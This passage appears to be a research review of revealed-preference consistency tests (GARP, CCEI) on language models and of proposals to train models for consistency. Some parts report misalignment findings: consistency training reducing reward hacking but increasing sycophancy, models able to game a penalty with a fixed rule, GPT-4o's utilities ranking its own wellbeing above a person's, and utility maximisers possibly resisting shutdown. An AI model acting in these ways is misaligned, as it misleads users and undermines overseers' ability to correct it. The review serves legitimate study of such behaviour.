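Low power is harder to rule out. Because the CCEI depends on the worst contradiction, a model can choose sensibly in many rounds and still score little better than a random chooser. A Houtman–Maks index would use more of the information. Seror used one when he gave 469 people in France a simpler priced survey in June 2024, with two questions about policy and 19 constrained rounds. The average was 0.82, meaning that a single ideal could explain between 15 and 16 of the rounds. None of the random data sets was perfectly consistent, but their average index can't be inferred from that, so the human result also lacks a proper baseline. Seror notes that even in people, low consistency could come from confusion or lack of effort rather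 than from their preferences.

Every constrained round of Seror's test used the same wording, so a model could pass in English and still reveal different preferences after a rewording. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on language models, cites a 2023 study in which models adapted their moral justifications to whatever political identity the prompt suggested. It also cites evidence that scores on one test of moral reasoning fall substantially when the prompt or language changes.

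### Menus of actions

A second extension drops budgets and comes from a software package's documentation rather than a research paper. PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents* describes a test of GPT-4o mini on five office tasks: routing support tickets, responding to system alerts, moderating content, screening job applicants and approving purchases.

Each task had five possible actions and ten short cases, which GPT-4o mini itself had written. For every case, the model picked one action from each of the ten possible pairs and from each of five sets of three. The developers repeated this with five system prompts per task, for a total of 3,750 choices at temperature 0.

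Choosing an action reveals it as preferred to every other action on the menu. The choices pass if these preferences contain no cycle, which is the strong axiom (SARP) applied to menus. The menus have no prices, so the CCEI and the money pump index can't be computed. A random chooser would still pass only about once in 2,000 attempts, because its picks give a consistent ranking across the ten pairs with probability 120/1,024, and its pick from each set of three then matches that ranking a third of the time.

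| Task | Cases passing at temperature 0 | Preference reversals |
|---|---|---|
| System alerts | 92% | 2 |
| Support tickets | 88% | 3 |
| Purchases | 84% | 8 |
| Content moderation | 82% | 9 |
| Job applicants | 74% | 15 |

The last column shows how many times adding a third action reversed the model's choice between the original two. In one case, GPT-4o mini preferred a phone screen to putting an applicant on hold, but chose the hold when automatic rejection was added as an option. People also tend to pick the middle of the options they are offered, which economists call the compromise effect.

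These pass rates contrast with GPT-4o mini's result in Seror's study, where 80 per cent of random data sets did at least as well as the model's choices. The same model was far more consistent when given two or three described actions than when given 100 rows of numbers, but the subject matter also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format.

PrefGraph gives no human baseline. According to its documentation, only 150 of the 250 combinations of case and prompt had enough data, but the pass rates appear to count all 250. The documentation also doesn't mention shuffling the actions. If their order was fixed, a model that always picked the first action listed would pass every time.

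The developers then asked for each choice 20 times at temperature 0.7 and tested whether the frequencies fitted a random utility model, in which the chooser draws a ranking from a fixed distribution each time. Average pass rates fell to between 54 and 74 per cent, and the rate for clear-cut moderation cases fell to 13 per cent. Only 8 to 12 per cent of menus produced mixed answers, so the developers conclude that the inconsistency is structural and not noise. But they describe no allowance for sampling error. Under a random utility model, adding an action to a menu can't make another action more popular. With 20 answers per menu, chance alone could produce a small increase of this kind.

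## Using consistency as a training signal

The studies so far used consistency scores to measure models, but two proposals from 2026 would use consistency to train them. Andrews suggests penalising a language model when its budget choices contradict each other. Aguiar and Kashaev train a forecasting model on the purchases of synthetic consumers who satisfy GARP.

### A penalty that needs no labels

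Most training signals for language models come from outside the model. People rate its answers, for example, or a program compares them with known solutions. A GARP check needs only the model's own choices, so Andrews proposes the following procedure:

1. A program generates budget problems with varied prices and incomes.
2. The model, in a fixed role, divides each budget among the goods.
3. The program computes the CCEI of the choices and sets the penalty to 1 − CCEI.

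A developer could report the penalty as a test result or include it in training. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for training models on consistency between related answers, and Andrews describes his penalties as instances of that programme. In one of the forms they list, the penalty gets a weight λ:

training objective = ordinary objective − λ × (1 − CCEI).

Andrews also suggests that a second model could propose new budget problems, using the first model's earlier penalties to find its weak points.

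All of this is a proposal. Andrews reports no training experiment, and searches in October 2026 found no study that trained a language model on 1 − CCEI. There is also little evidence on how existing training affects the scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* found no study that ran GARP tests on models trained with several newer methods of learning from human preferences.

### Why Andrews chose the CCEI

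Andrews prefers the CCEI to the money pump index because it changes continuously with the choices. The money pump index can jump when a choice barely changes, as in the variations on pair C, so a penalty based on it could give a large reward for a trivial change.

Continuity may matter less than this suggests. A language model writes its choices as text, so a trainer can't simply backpropagate the penalty from the chosen amounts to the model's parameters. A likely alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the model would produce several sets of answers and training would make the higher-scoring sets more likely. This works even with pass-or-fail scores, although a continuous score also gives credit for partial improvement.

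Another drawback of the CCEI as a training signal is that it depends only on the worst cycle. Suppose a batch of 25 choices contains two separate contradictions, one that alone would give a CCEI of 0.80 and one that alone would give 0.85. Fixing the milder contradiction leaves the CCEI at 0.80 and the penalty at 0.20, so the model gets no credit for it. An average over contradictions would reflect the improvement.

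### Rewording and harder budgets

To penalise violations that come from rewording, Andrews would generate the prices and income first, write several descriptions of each problem, and include the answers to all of them in the data set.

Rewording an identical budget isn't enough to produce a penalty, though, even if the model's choice changes. Suppose a model has 100 to spend at prices (1, 1) and chooses (80, 20) under one wording and (20, 80) under another. Both bundles cost 100, so under GARP the choices are consistent with indifference and the penalty is zero. Andrews's first version, from February 2026, implied that any such disagreement would count as a violation. The August version refers only to violations that arise from paraphrases, which is more accurate.

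Disagreements can also show up when the prices differ. Suppose the prices are (1.25, 0.8) under the first wording, and the model again spends 80 on the first good and 20 on the second, which buys (64, 25). Under the second wording, it still chooses (20, 80) at prices (1, 1). Each bundle would have cost 89 at the other bundle's prices, so the CCEI is 0.89 and the penalty is 0.11. The contradiction would not show up with the reverse price change, so each wording should be tested on many different budgets.

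Pooling choices across wordings cannot raise a CCEI, because adding choices never removes a violation. If GPT-3.5's social choices under both price framings had been pooled, the average CCEI could not have exceeded 0.698, its average when prices were given in points per unit.

Andrews expects the penalty to have more effect in richer settings than the two-good budgets used so far, and in February he specified more goods and more choices. More choices make the test harder to pass by chance, but many more goods can make it easier. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) shows that when there are many goods, someone who divides the budget at random almost always satisfies GARP.

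For example, suppose income is 100 in every round and each price is independently 1 or 2 with equal probability. The cost of an old bundle at new prices, as a share of the budget, is the average ratio of new to old prices, weighted by spending on each good. With many goods and random spending, this is close to the simple average of the ratios. A ratio is 1 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time and ½ a quarter of the time, which averages 1.125. Almost every bundle would therefore have been about 12.5 per cent over budget in any other round, so the choices reveal no preferences and can't contradict each other.

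This doesn't count against using three or four goods, which would also allow longer cycles in which no two choices contradict each other. But a test with dozens of goods would need carefully chosen prices.

### Choices that depend on beliefs

GARP can't test whether a model's choices follow from stable beliefs about what will happen. Andrews therefore adds a penalty based on an axiom that Echenique and Saito published in 2015. It applies when someone divides money between claims that pay out in different states of the world, such as rain and sunshine. A buyer satisfies the axiom if and only if the choices could have come from maximising

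μ₁u(x₁) + μ₂u(x₂) + … ,

where μₛ is the buyer's probability for state s, xₛ is the payoff in that state, and u is a single increasing, concave utility function for money. The probabilities and u must stay the same in every round, and every state must have a positive probability.

In words, the axiom compares larger payoffs with smaller ones and requires that, on balance, the buyer didn't pay higher prices for the larger ones. A buyer may reasonably pay a higher price for money in a more likely state, or get smaller payoffs in a round with less to spend. The axiom allows for both by applying only to sets of comparisons in which each state and each round supplies the larger payoff as often as the smaller one.

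For example, a buyer has 100 to spend. Each dollar paid if it rains has a price of 2, and each dollar paid if it is sunny has a price of 1. The buyer chooses 40 rain dollars and 20 sun dollars. In the next round, the buyer has 50 to spend, the prices are reversed, and the buyer chooses 10 rain dollars and 20 sun dollars.

These choices satisfy GARP. The second bundle was affordable in the first round, but the first would have cost 80 in the second round, when the buyer had only 50. Yet no fixed beliefs explain both choices. Buying more rain dollars than sunshine dollars at twice the price makes sense only if rain is at least twice as likely as sunshine, because under a concave u an extra dollar is never worth more when the buyer already has more. By the same reasoning, the second choice requires sunshine to be at least twice as likely as rain.

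Andrews measures the size of a violation by adapting the idea behind the CCEI. He counts one payoff as larger than another only if it remains larger after being multiplied by a number e. His index E is the largest e at which the choices satisfy the weakened axiom, and the penalty is 1 − E. In the example, both comparisons involve a payoff twice as large as the other (40 against 20, and 20 against 10), so neither counts once e falls to 0.5. The penalty is therefore 0.5, while the CCEI penalty is zero.

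Andrews proves that E equals 1 exactly when the axiom holds, so this index has no equivalent of pair C. At fixed prices, it also changes continuously with the payoffs, as long as all payoffs are positive. The index in his February version depended only on which payoffs were larger, not on how much larger, so small changes in the choices often left it unchanged.

Andrews warns that this standard may be too narrow because it rules out ambiguity aversion, the tendency to prefer known risks to unknown ones. That tendency might be useful in a model giving advice under real uncertainty, but the penalty would train it away. He points to weaker axioms that would allow ambiguity aversion. He also found no earlier study applying the Echenique–Saito axiom, or a related test, to a language model's choices.

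### Related experiments since the proposal

Andrews and Sarkar (2026) later tested a related idea about beliefs in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measuring whether 15 models gave coherent probabilities for stock returns. Their score is the profit a trader could guarantee, per dollar staked, by betting against the stated probabilities. It ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, and irrelevant details in the prompt could raise it tenfold. This supports using such a score for evaluation, but they didn't train a model on it.

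In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) trained models on worked examples, without a GARP penalty. They asked six small models for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out, then asked them whether to intervene, given the cost of each kind of mistake. If unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, intervening is right whenever the probability is at least 100/1,100, or about 9 per cent. When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted their stated probabilities.

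Yamin and colleagues trained each model on the decisions that its own probabilities implied. Every model contradicted itself less often afterwards, and the improvement carried over well to new subjects, such as from finance to medicine, but less well to new ways of describing the costs. Models trained to answer directly still contradicted themselves in 16 to 43 per cent of decisions that used a class of descriptions left out of training. Andrews's penalty might have the same problem. GPT-3.5's scores fell sharply because the question stated prices differently, and training on one way of stating prices might not fix inconsistency under another.

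### Learning from synthetic consumers

Aguiar and Kashaev put consistency into the training data. They used Chronos-2, an Amazon model with about 120 million parameters that forecasts time series (sequences of numbers over time). Chronos-2 is not a language model, and it predicted other people's purchases rather than making choices of its own.

Aguiar and Kashaev generated 50,000 synthetic consumers, each with 50 rounds of purchases. In every round, the program drew prices for three goods and divided a budget of 100 among them at random. It kept the purchase if the consumer's history still satisfied GARP, and otherwise drew again. They then fine-tuned Chronos-2 on 40,000 of these histories and used the rest for validation.

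They tested the model on the 154 people from the earlier three-good experiment, most of whom violated GARP. For each person, the model received the first 35 choices and the prices of the coming rounds, and predicted the next 1, 5, 10 or 15 choices. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and actual bundles, so lower is better.

| Rounds predicted | Random division | Chronos-2 before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Reduction from fine-tuning |
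|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.48 | 20.53 | 14.09 | 31% |
| 5 | 29.98 | 16.97 | 14.04 | 17% |
| 10 | 29.75 | 16.83 | 13.92 | 17% |
| 15 | 29.95 | 17.29 | 14.23 | 18% |

The fine-tuned model's error was about 14 at every horizon. The gain was larger for a single round because the original model forecast that round unusually poorly. Over ten rounds, fine-tuning improved the predictions for 121 people and worsened them for 33.

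#### The missing comparison

These results don't show that consistency caused the improvement, because Aguiar and Kashaev did not train a version on synthetic consumers who violate GARP. They compared the fine-tuned model only with the original Chronos-2 and with random divisions of the budget.

That comparison matters because the synthetic data also contain simpler patterns. Every synthetic consumer spends exactly 100. Before the GARP check, each also spends a third of the budget on each good on average, so the average quantity of a good is about 33 divided by its price. Training on random consumers would therefore teach Chronos-2 that total spending is fixed and that people buy less of a good when its price rises. The original model may not have learned either pattern.

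The right control would use the same program without the GARP check, which would take little compute. If the control's error also fell to about 14, the gain would have come from learning how budgets work. If its error stayed clearly higher, consistency would explain some of the gain.

The published procedure also may not guarantee that the synthetic consumers were consistent. The program stops redrawing after a maximum number of attempts and, as written, keeps the last purchase even if it violates GARP. Aguiar and Kashaev don't report the limit or how often the program reached it.

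Aguiar and Kashaev found that the fine-tuned model was better at predicting people with higher CCEIs, with a correlation of 0.456. But consistent people may be easier for any model to predict, and they don't report the same correlation for the original model.

### Objections to the penalty

Aguiar and Kashaev see their method as complementary to Andrews's, but they raise three objections to his penalty. One is that it may affect the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters, in unexpected ways. Nobody can tell whether it does without an experiment. The concern is more credible because the CCEI depends on its worst cycle, so the choices that determine the penalty can change abruptly from one training step to the next.

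They also object that someone has to choose the weight λ. If it is too small, the penalty has no effect, and if it is too large, the model may lose useful abilities as it becomes more consistent. This is a real difficulty but a routine one, since developers can compare several weights on held-out tasks. Using synthetic data requires similar decisions about prices, spending patterns and the amount of training.

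Their last objection is that indices such as the CCEI are unreliable. They cite Nitsch and colleagues, who found that the scores rank people poorly, partly because people differ so little from each other. This matters less for a training penalty, which only needs to fall when a model becomes more consistent, and a developer can average it over many batches to reduce noise. The objection still applies to question format, because averaging over batches in one layout doesn't show how consistent the model is in others. Andrews's paraphrases address this only if they include changes as large as a new price framing or a menu.

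### Satisfying the penalty with a fixed rule

A more basic problem is that a model could reduce the penalty to zero by always spending the same share of its budget on each good. If it spends a share α on the first good and the rest on the second, its choices maximise the utility function a^α × b^(1−α), where a and b are the quantities it buys, so they satisfy GARP whatever the prices and wording. The equal split that would have beaten GPT-3.5's scores is the case α = 0.5.

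More demanding budgets don't help, and neither does a second model that searches for difficult prices, because there are no contradictions to find. The Echenique–Saito penalty is also zero, because someone with logarithmic utility who assigns each state a probability equal to its share of the spending would choose exactly these fixed shares.

Training might well lead a model to repeat one answer, since that is easier than working out how to respond to prices. GPT-3.5 could have learned to answer "50, 50" every time without getting any better at interpreting prices in points per unit.

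A single-author preprint, *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), provides some evidence of a similar failure with beliefs. Dragonevskiy trained small language models to avoid stating probabilities that a trader could exploit. The training greatly reduced contradictions between statements and their negations, but half the runs collapsed into what he calls an uninformative equilibrium. For example, a model that gives every statement and its negation a probability of 50 per cent is coherent on such pairs, but its answers are useless. The method met all the preregistered criteria once he added a term for calibration, which rewards probabilities that match how often statements are true.

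Calibration requires some known answers, so it gives up part of the advantage of a label-free penalty. Ordinary budget questions have no correct answers, but a developer could add questions with a stated goal, such as buying equal quantities of two goods, and a program could compute the right answers. A model that always spent half its budget on each good would fail these questions whenever the prices differed.

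Pres and colleagues recognise the general risk of degenerate solutions and recommend either combining consistency training with ordinary helpfulness training or limiting how far the model can move from its earlier behaviour. If helpfulness training rarely includes budget questions, though, it might not prevent a fixed spending rule, because the model could learn the rule for those questions and leave its other answers unchanged.

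Andrews calls coherence "in important respects value-neutral" and says a coherent model's beliefs and utility function could both be terrible. For example, a financial adviser that put every client's savings into the riskiest asset would have a penalty of zero. Andrews therefore presents the penalty as an addition to other training signals, not as an objective on its own.

Training a model to be consistent can change how it behaves, even if coherence as a standard favours no particular values. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven kinds of consistency training to 108 models that they deliberately trained to misbehave. The training usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. But it tended to increase sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's wrong answers. Sycophancy fell in only 12 to 42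 per cent of runs, depending on the method.

None of the seven methods used a revealed-preference index. Africa and Mani suspect that much of the effect came from training models on their own outputs, regardless of which outputs the method selected. Andrews's penalty might have a different effect, but an experiment on it should measure sycophancy and similar faults as well as the CCEI.

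## What a high or low score says about a model's goals

Afriat's theorem guarantees only that some utility function fits a consistent set of choices. It doesn't show what the model's goals are, whether they are good, or whether the model would pursue them in other settings. A low score is ambiguous too, because a model with a stable goal can fail the test.

### What a perfect score leaves open

Andrews notes that many different utility functions may fit the same choices. Two consistent purchases can also place almost no restriction on the next one. The buyer in the first worked example had 100 to spend each time and chose (25, 50) at prices (2, 1) and (50, 25) at prices (1, 2). The buyer's third choice, (50, 50) at prices (1, 1), satisfied GARP, but so would almost any other bundle (a, b) with a + b = 100.

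The new bundle could contradict the earlier choices only if the buyer could have afforded it in one of the old rounds. It would have cost 2a + b = 100 + a in the first round and a + 2b = 100 + b in the second, which is over budget unless a or b is zero. Even (1, 99) and (99, 1) would pass. A full set of 25 varied budgets would narrow the range of bundles that pass, but would give no information about goods the experiment never offered.

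The theorem also doesn't show that a model contains anything like a utility function. The program that always answers "50, 50" behaves as if it were maximising a × b, but it never calculates that product.

Consistent choices also aren't necessarily good for anyone. A model that spends everything on the first good in every round has a perfect CCEI of 1. But if a user's utility is a × b, where a and b are the quantities of the two goods, those choices always give the user a utility of 0, the lowest possible on any budget line.

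### Two consistent rules that fail together

A model can score perfectly in each of two settings without having the same preferences in both. Suppose it always spends 80 per cent of its budget on the first good under one wording, and always 20 per cent under another. Spending fixed shares of the budget satisfies GARP at any prices, so a researcher who scores the two wordings separately gets a CCEI of 1 both times.

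Now pool one choice from each wording. With 100 to spend at prices (2, 1), the first rule buys (40, 20). At prices (1, 2), the second rule buys (20, 40). These are the choices in pair A, so the pooled CCEI is 0.80. (GPT-3.5's losses with prices in points per unit were a different problem, since its choices contradicted each other within that one wording.)

The contradiction depends on the prices. If the two wordings swap budgets, the first rule yields (80, 10) and the second yields (10, 80). Each bundle would have cost 170 in the other round, so the choices satisfy GARP.

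Testing both wordings on more budgets makes a contradiction easier to find, but it can't bring the CCEI for these two rules below 0.80. To see why, take any link in a cycle of choices with a budget of 100 in every round. Let s be the share that the next bundle's rule spends on the first good, and let r₁ and r₂ be this round's prices divided by the next round's. At this round's prices, the next bundle would cost the following share of the budget:

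s r₁ + (1 − s) r₂ ≥ 2√(s(1 − s)) × √(r₁r₂).

The inequality holds because the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product. The price ratios around a cycle multiply to 1, so at least one link must have a ratio of 2√(s(1 − s)) or more. This lower bound is 0.80 when s is 0.8 or 0.2.

By the same formula, a model that switched between 60 and 40 per cent would score at least 0.979, and one that switched between 65 and 35 per cent would score at least 0.953. Both would count as rational under the usual 0.95 threshold, even though the wording determined which good they favoured. Comparing average spending shares under the two wordings would show the switch more clearly than a pooled CCEI.

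### A low score from a stable goal

Pair A could also come from a buyer with one fixed goal. Suppose the buyer wants as little of both goods as possible and minimises a² + b², but must spend the whole budget on them. The buyer then chooses (40, 20) on the first budget line and (20, 40) on the second. The CCEI is again 0.80, because the test assumes that buyers prefer more of each good, and this buyer prefers less.

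Satiation causes a milder version of the same problem. A buyer who wants exactly 20 units of each good, and picks the bundle closest to that, chooses (36, 28) and (28, 36). Each bundle would have cost 92 in the other round, so the CCEI is 0.92. If the experiment allowed buyers to leave money unspent, this buyer would spend only 60, while a model following the two spending rules would still spend 100.

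A researcher who has only the score can't tell these explanations apart, but further observations could.

| Possible cause of a low score | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic slips | The model also makes mistakes when the question states a goal, such as buying equal quantities, and a calculator removes them |
| Misread prices | The choices become consistent when the researcher rescores them at the prices the model may have read |
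| Random sampling | Answers to an identical question vary between new conversations, and the score recovers at temperature 0 |
| Shifting preferences | The choices pass within each wording or conversation but fail when pooled |
| Satiation | The model leaves money unspent when it can |
| A goal outside the listed goods | The choices respond to something that is not in the bundle |

Rescoring a model's choices at inverted prices could show that a low score comes from a misreading. Suppose a model puts all its points on whichever good gives the better return, but reads "5 points per dollar" as 5 dollars per point. It always buys the more expensive good and scores badly, but the same choices are perfectly consistent at the inverted prices.

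A model that splits money with a stranger over 25 rounds might have a goal outside the listed goods, such as equalising their total payoffs. It would then favour whoever was behind, even at a poor exchange rate. Editing the displayed history to put the other person behind would change its next choice. Starting a new conversation for each round should make its choices consistent, since there would be no earlier totals to correct.

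If a language model draws a new preference at random each time it answers, its shifting preferences are hard to tell apart from random sampling. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) uses two statistical models to deal with this. The first, weak stochastic transitivity, requires that if P(AB) and P(BC) are both at least ½, so is P(AC), where P(AB) is the probability of choosing A over B. The second, the mixture model, assumes that every answer comes from some consistent ranking drawn at random, which implies that P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1 for any three options.

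A chooser might have three consistent rankings instead of one, ABC, BCA and CAB, and draw from them equally often. It then picks A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. These majority choices form a cycle, which violates weak stochastic transitivity. But they fit the mixture model, which requires the probability of picking A over B, plus that of B over C, minus that of A over C, to be at most 1. Here the total is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1.

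Song and colleagues collected 60,000 choices between gambles from ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. They calculated 600 Bayes factors, which compare how well two statistical models explain the data, and found substantial evidence of intransitive choice in only 11 of them. All 11 came from versions that Meta had fine-tuned for chat or for following instructions.

However, they combined the answers from both orders of each pair. A model that always picked the first gamble listed would choose each gamble half the time and satisfy both conditions, so the low number of violations is only weak evidence that the models had preferences about the gambles.

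### Preferences over many kinds of outcome

Budget experiments with two goods can't show whether a model has one ranking that covers money, politics and human lives. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such a ranking by asking 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and treated a model's preference as a probability.

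They then fitted a utility function with some randomness. The utility of each outcome x follows a normal distribution with mean μₓ and variance σₓ², which gives

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better for larger models. Among three outcomes chosen at random, the probability of a cycle fell below 1 per cent for the largest models.

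Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the fitted utilities predicted decisions outside the original format by asking open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This evidence is useful, and a budget score doesn't provide it, but the result is hard to judge without knowing how often a random answer would match.

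They also looked for utilities inside the models by training linear probes (simple predictors) on the models' activations. For larger models, the probes were nearly as accurate as the directly fitted utilities. The activations therefore contain information about which outcomes a model will favour, but a probe can't show that the model uses this information to choose. Testing that would require changing the relevant activations and checking whether the choices change as predicted.

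Some of the values were alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's.

#### Small changes to the options

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar argue in *Incoherent Values?* (2026) that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy. They tested whether a model's preferences extended to slightly better and worse versions of the same outcomes. A model that prefers A to B, and an improved A to the original A, should also prefer the improved A to B.

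Ajayi and colleagues built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from worst to best. Sixteen model configurations compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. For any one statement, the share of comparisons in which a model prefers the outcome should never fall as the outcome improves. On average, 59.5 per cent of these seven-point curves never fell, with results ranging from 10.1 per cent for a base version of GLM-4.5 to 80.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

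When the models directly compared two rungs of the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. The failures therefore point to a conflict between two kinds of comparison. A model that answers one kind well might seem coherent despite this conflict.

The conflict between these results and those of Mazeika and colleagues is smaller than the percentages make it look. A curve fails if it falls at any of its six steps. If the steps were independent and each failed about 8 per cent of the time, about 60 per cent of the curves would still pass. The steps also compare close variants of one outcome, which should be harder to rank consistently than three outcomes drawn at random from 500. If a curve's seven win rates were all different and came in random order, its chance of passing would be 1 in 5,040.

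However, a model can pass this test by rejecting all seven versions or always picking the first option, since either gives a flat curve. Opus 4.6 had flat average curves, and with reasoning only 58.0 per cent of its comparisons showed a significant trend across the rungs, against an average of 77.2 per cent. Some of its high score may come from not responding to the changes, much as always splitting equally passes GARP without responding to prices. But a flat curve can also be reasonable if the other statement is far better or far worse than every version.

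Ajayi and colleagues found no clear improvement with model size, but reasoning improved monotonicity in five of the six models they tested both ways.

| Model | Curves that never fell, without reasoning | Curves that never fell, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
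| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

#### Gambles and reasoning

Tak and colleagues also found that reasoning helped in their tests of the four axioms of expected utility. They asked about the same pair of options in both orders (completeness) and checked sets of three options for cycles (transitivity). They varied the odds of a gamble in steps of five percentage points and checked whether the model switched between the gamble and a sure amount only once (continuity). They mixed the same third gamble into both options and checked whether the preference reversed (independence).

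These tests cover probabilities, which an ordinary GARP test ignores. But in the continuity and independence tests, the model was instructed to maximise its monetary gain. With that goal, the questions have correct answers, so reasoning may have improved the model's calculations without making its own preferences more stable.

A model's written reasoning may also explain little about its choice. In one printed example, Qwen3-8B had to choose between $20 and $30. It wrote that it couldn't choose and should respond "Indifferent", but then chose the $30.

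#### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

In a preregistered experiment in 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 answered 25,920 questions about gambles. In the main pairs of gambles, one offered a likely, modest prize and the other an unlikely, larger one. In separate conversations, each model chose between the two and named a selling price for each.

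Prices are numbers, so a model's average prices always produce a ranking without cycles. A test that used only prices could therefore never find an intransitive preference. The experiment instead compared the ranking from prices with the ranking from choices. Let c be the share of answers that chose the safer gamble, and v the probability that it received the higher price, with ties counted as half. The inconsistency rate is

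c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

In the main format, this rate was 48.4 per cent at the models' lowest reasoning settings and 30.7 per cent at their highest. Most of the inconsistency came from choosing the safer gamble while pricing the riskier one higher (38.9 of the 48.4 percentage points, and 25.4 of the 30.7). Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s. The models were rarely inconsistent when one gamble was plainly better, so a general inability to compare gambles doesn't explain the result.

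The formula's treatment of ties may overstate inconsistency. Some pairs had nearly equal expected values. A model that priced both gambles the same and always chose the safer one would have c = 1 and v = ½, which gives an inconsistency rate of 50 per cent. Yet these answers are compatible with indifference, which GARP allows. Separating ties from strict reversals would show how much of the measured inconsistency comes from strict reversals.

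The experiment adds to the work on budget scores by comparing models' choices between options with the prices they give for the same options, in much newer models than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. This is the pooling problem in practice, because choices and prices can each look coherent on their own and still imply different rankings.

### The score as decision quality

Chen and colleagues treated GPT-3.5's score as evidence about the quality of its decisions. This reading is best supported when a model chooses for someone else, because the researcher doesn't need to know what the model or that person wants.

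If a model makes the choices in pair A for a user who always wants more and whose preferences are the same in both rounds, at least one choice is a mistake, whatever the user's tastes. If the user likes (40, 20) at least as much as (20, 40), the second choice was a mistake, because the 100 spent on it would have bought (60, 20). If the user prefers (20, 40), the first choice was a mistake, because the 100 spent on it would have bought (30, 40).

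On this reading, the cause of a violation matters for fixing it but not for judging the decision. A misread price can harm the user as much as an unstable preference, so the score should include the effects of question format. The model's own satiation doesn't excuse a violation either if the user wants more.

The argument works only for low scores. In the example of the user with utility a × b, a perfectly consistent adviser can give the worst possible advice. To assess advice, a developer therefore also needs to know something about the user's preferences.

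### Coherence as a precondition

Andrews gives the score a more limited role. He thinks searching for a model's utilities is most applicable when the model acts coherently enough for a suitable objective to exist. A researcher would first test for consistency, then examine which beliefs and utility functions could explain the choices.

The best reason to test consistency before estimating a model's values is that a fitting procedure produces estimates even from random answers, which is why Seror's estimates of moral ideals were hard to interpret. By comparing the model's consistency with that of random answers, a researcher can avoid treating such estimates as the model's values.

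However, an exact GARP pass would be too strict a precondition. Most people in the three-good experiment failed it, and it would be strange to conclude that they had no preferences. More people pass at a looser threshold such as 0.95, but so does the model that switches between 60 and 40 per cent depending on the wording.

A passing score is also compatible with a range of utility functions, as the example with prices (1, 1) showed. The researcher should next test the model on new budgets where those functions predict different choices. If no function that fitted the first choices predicts the new ones, the original pass was little evidence of a lasting goal.

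### The case against rational-choice theory

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) challenges the assumption that rational agents must maximise a utility function. It also argues that knowing an agent maximises one is not very informative, because many kinds of behaviour, including doing nothing at all, fit some utility function.

This objection needs qualifying for budget tests, since almost all random choosers fail them. GARP is informative because the researcher fixes the list of goods and assumes that more is better. If utility could also depend on the wording or the round number, any set of choices would pass, because a utility function could give the highest value to whatever the model chose each time. A hidden goal is therefore a useful explanation for a low score only if it predicts new choices.

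Behaviour can also leave it unclear whether a model is trying to maximise or minimise something. Tan and colleagues cite a 2018 result that preferring simpler explanations can't rule out that people act to satisfy their preferences as little as possible. In a budget experiment, spending everything on the first good could mean maximising the quantity of that good or minimising the product of the two goods' quantities. The CCEI is 1 in both cases.

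They also argue that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation by refusing any option it likes less than one it previously turned down. Such an agent may have no ranking between two options because it values them in ways it can't convert into a common unit.

In pair A, the buyer first turned down (30, 40) and later accepted (20, 40), which contains less of the first good and the same amount of the second. The rule would have prevented this only if the buyer remembered the earlier offer. A model that answers each budget in a new conversation can't follow the rule. Contradictions between its conversations may therefore reflect incomplete preferences and missing memory, and they don't show that it would accept exploitative trades within one conversation.

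Tan and colleagues also argue that incoherence across contexts can be desirable. People use a tool for different purposes in different settings and don't want it to pursue one goal everywhere. Sufficiently capable agents that maximise a single utility function may also seek power and resist shutdown, for a wide range of functions. A low score on choices pooled across roles might then mean that the model adapts to its task as intended.

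This is compatible with Andrews's advice to fix a role and test consistency within it. The main disagreement is about whether a model should also be coherent across roles, which a CCEI can't settle. But coherence within a role is still a demanding standard. An assistant that recommends one investment and then puts a higher price on the other has contradicted itself within a single role, so the need to serve different purposes doesn't excuse the contradiction.
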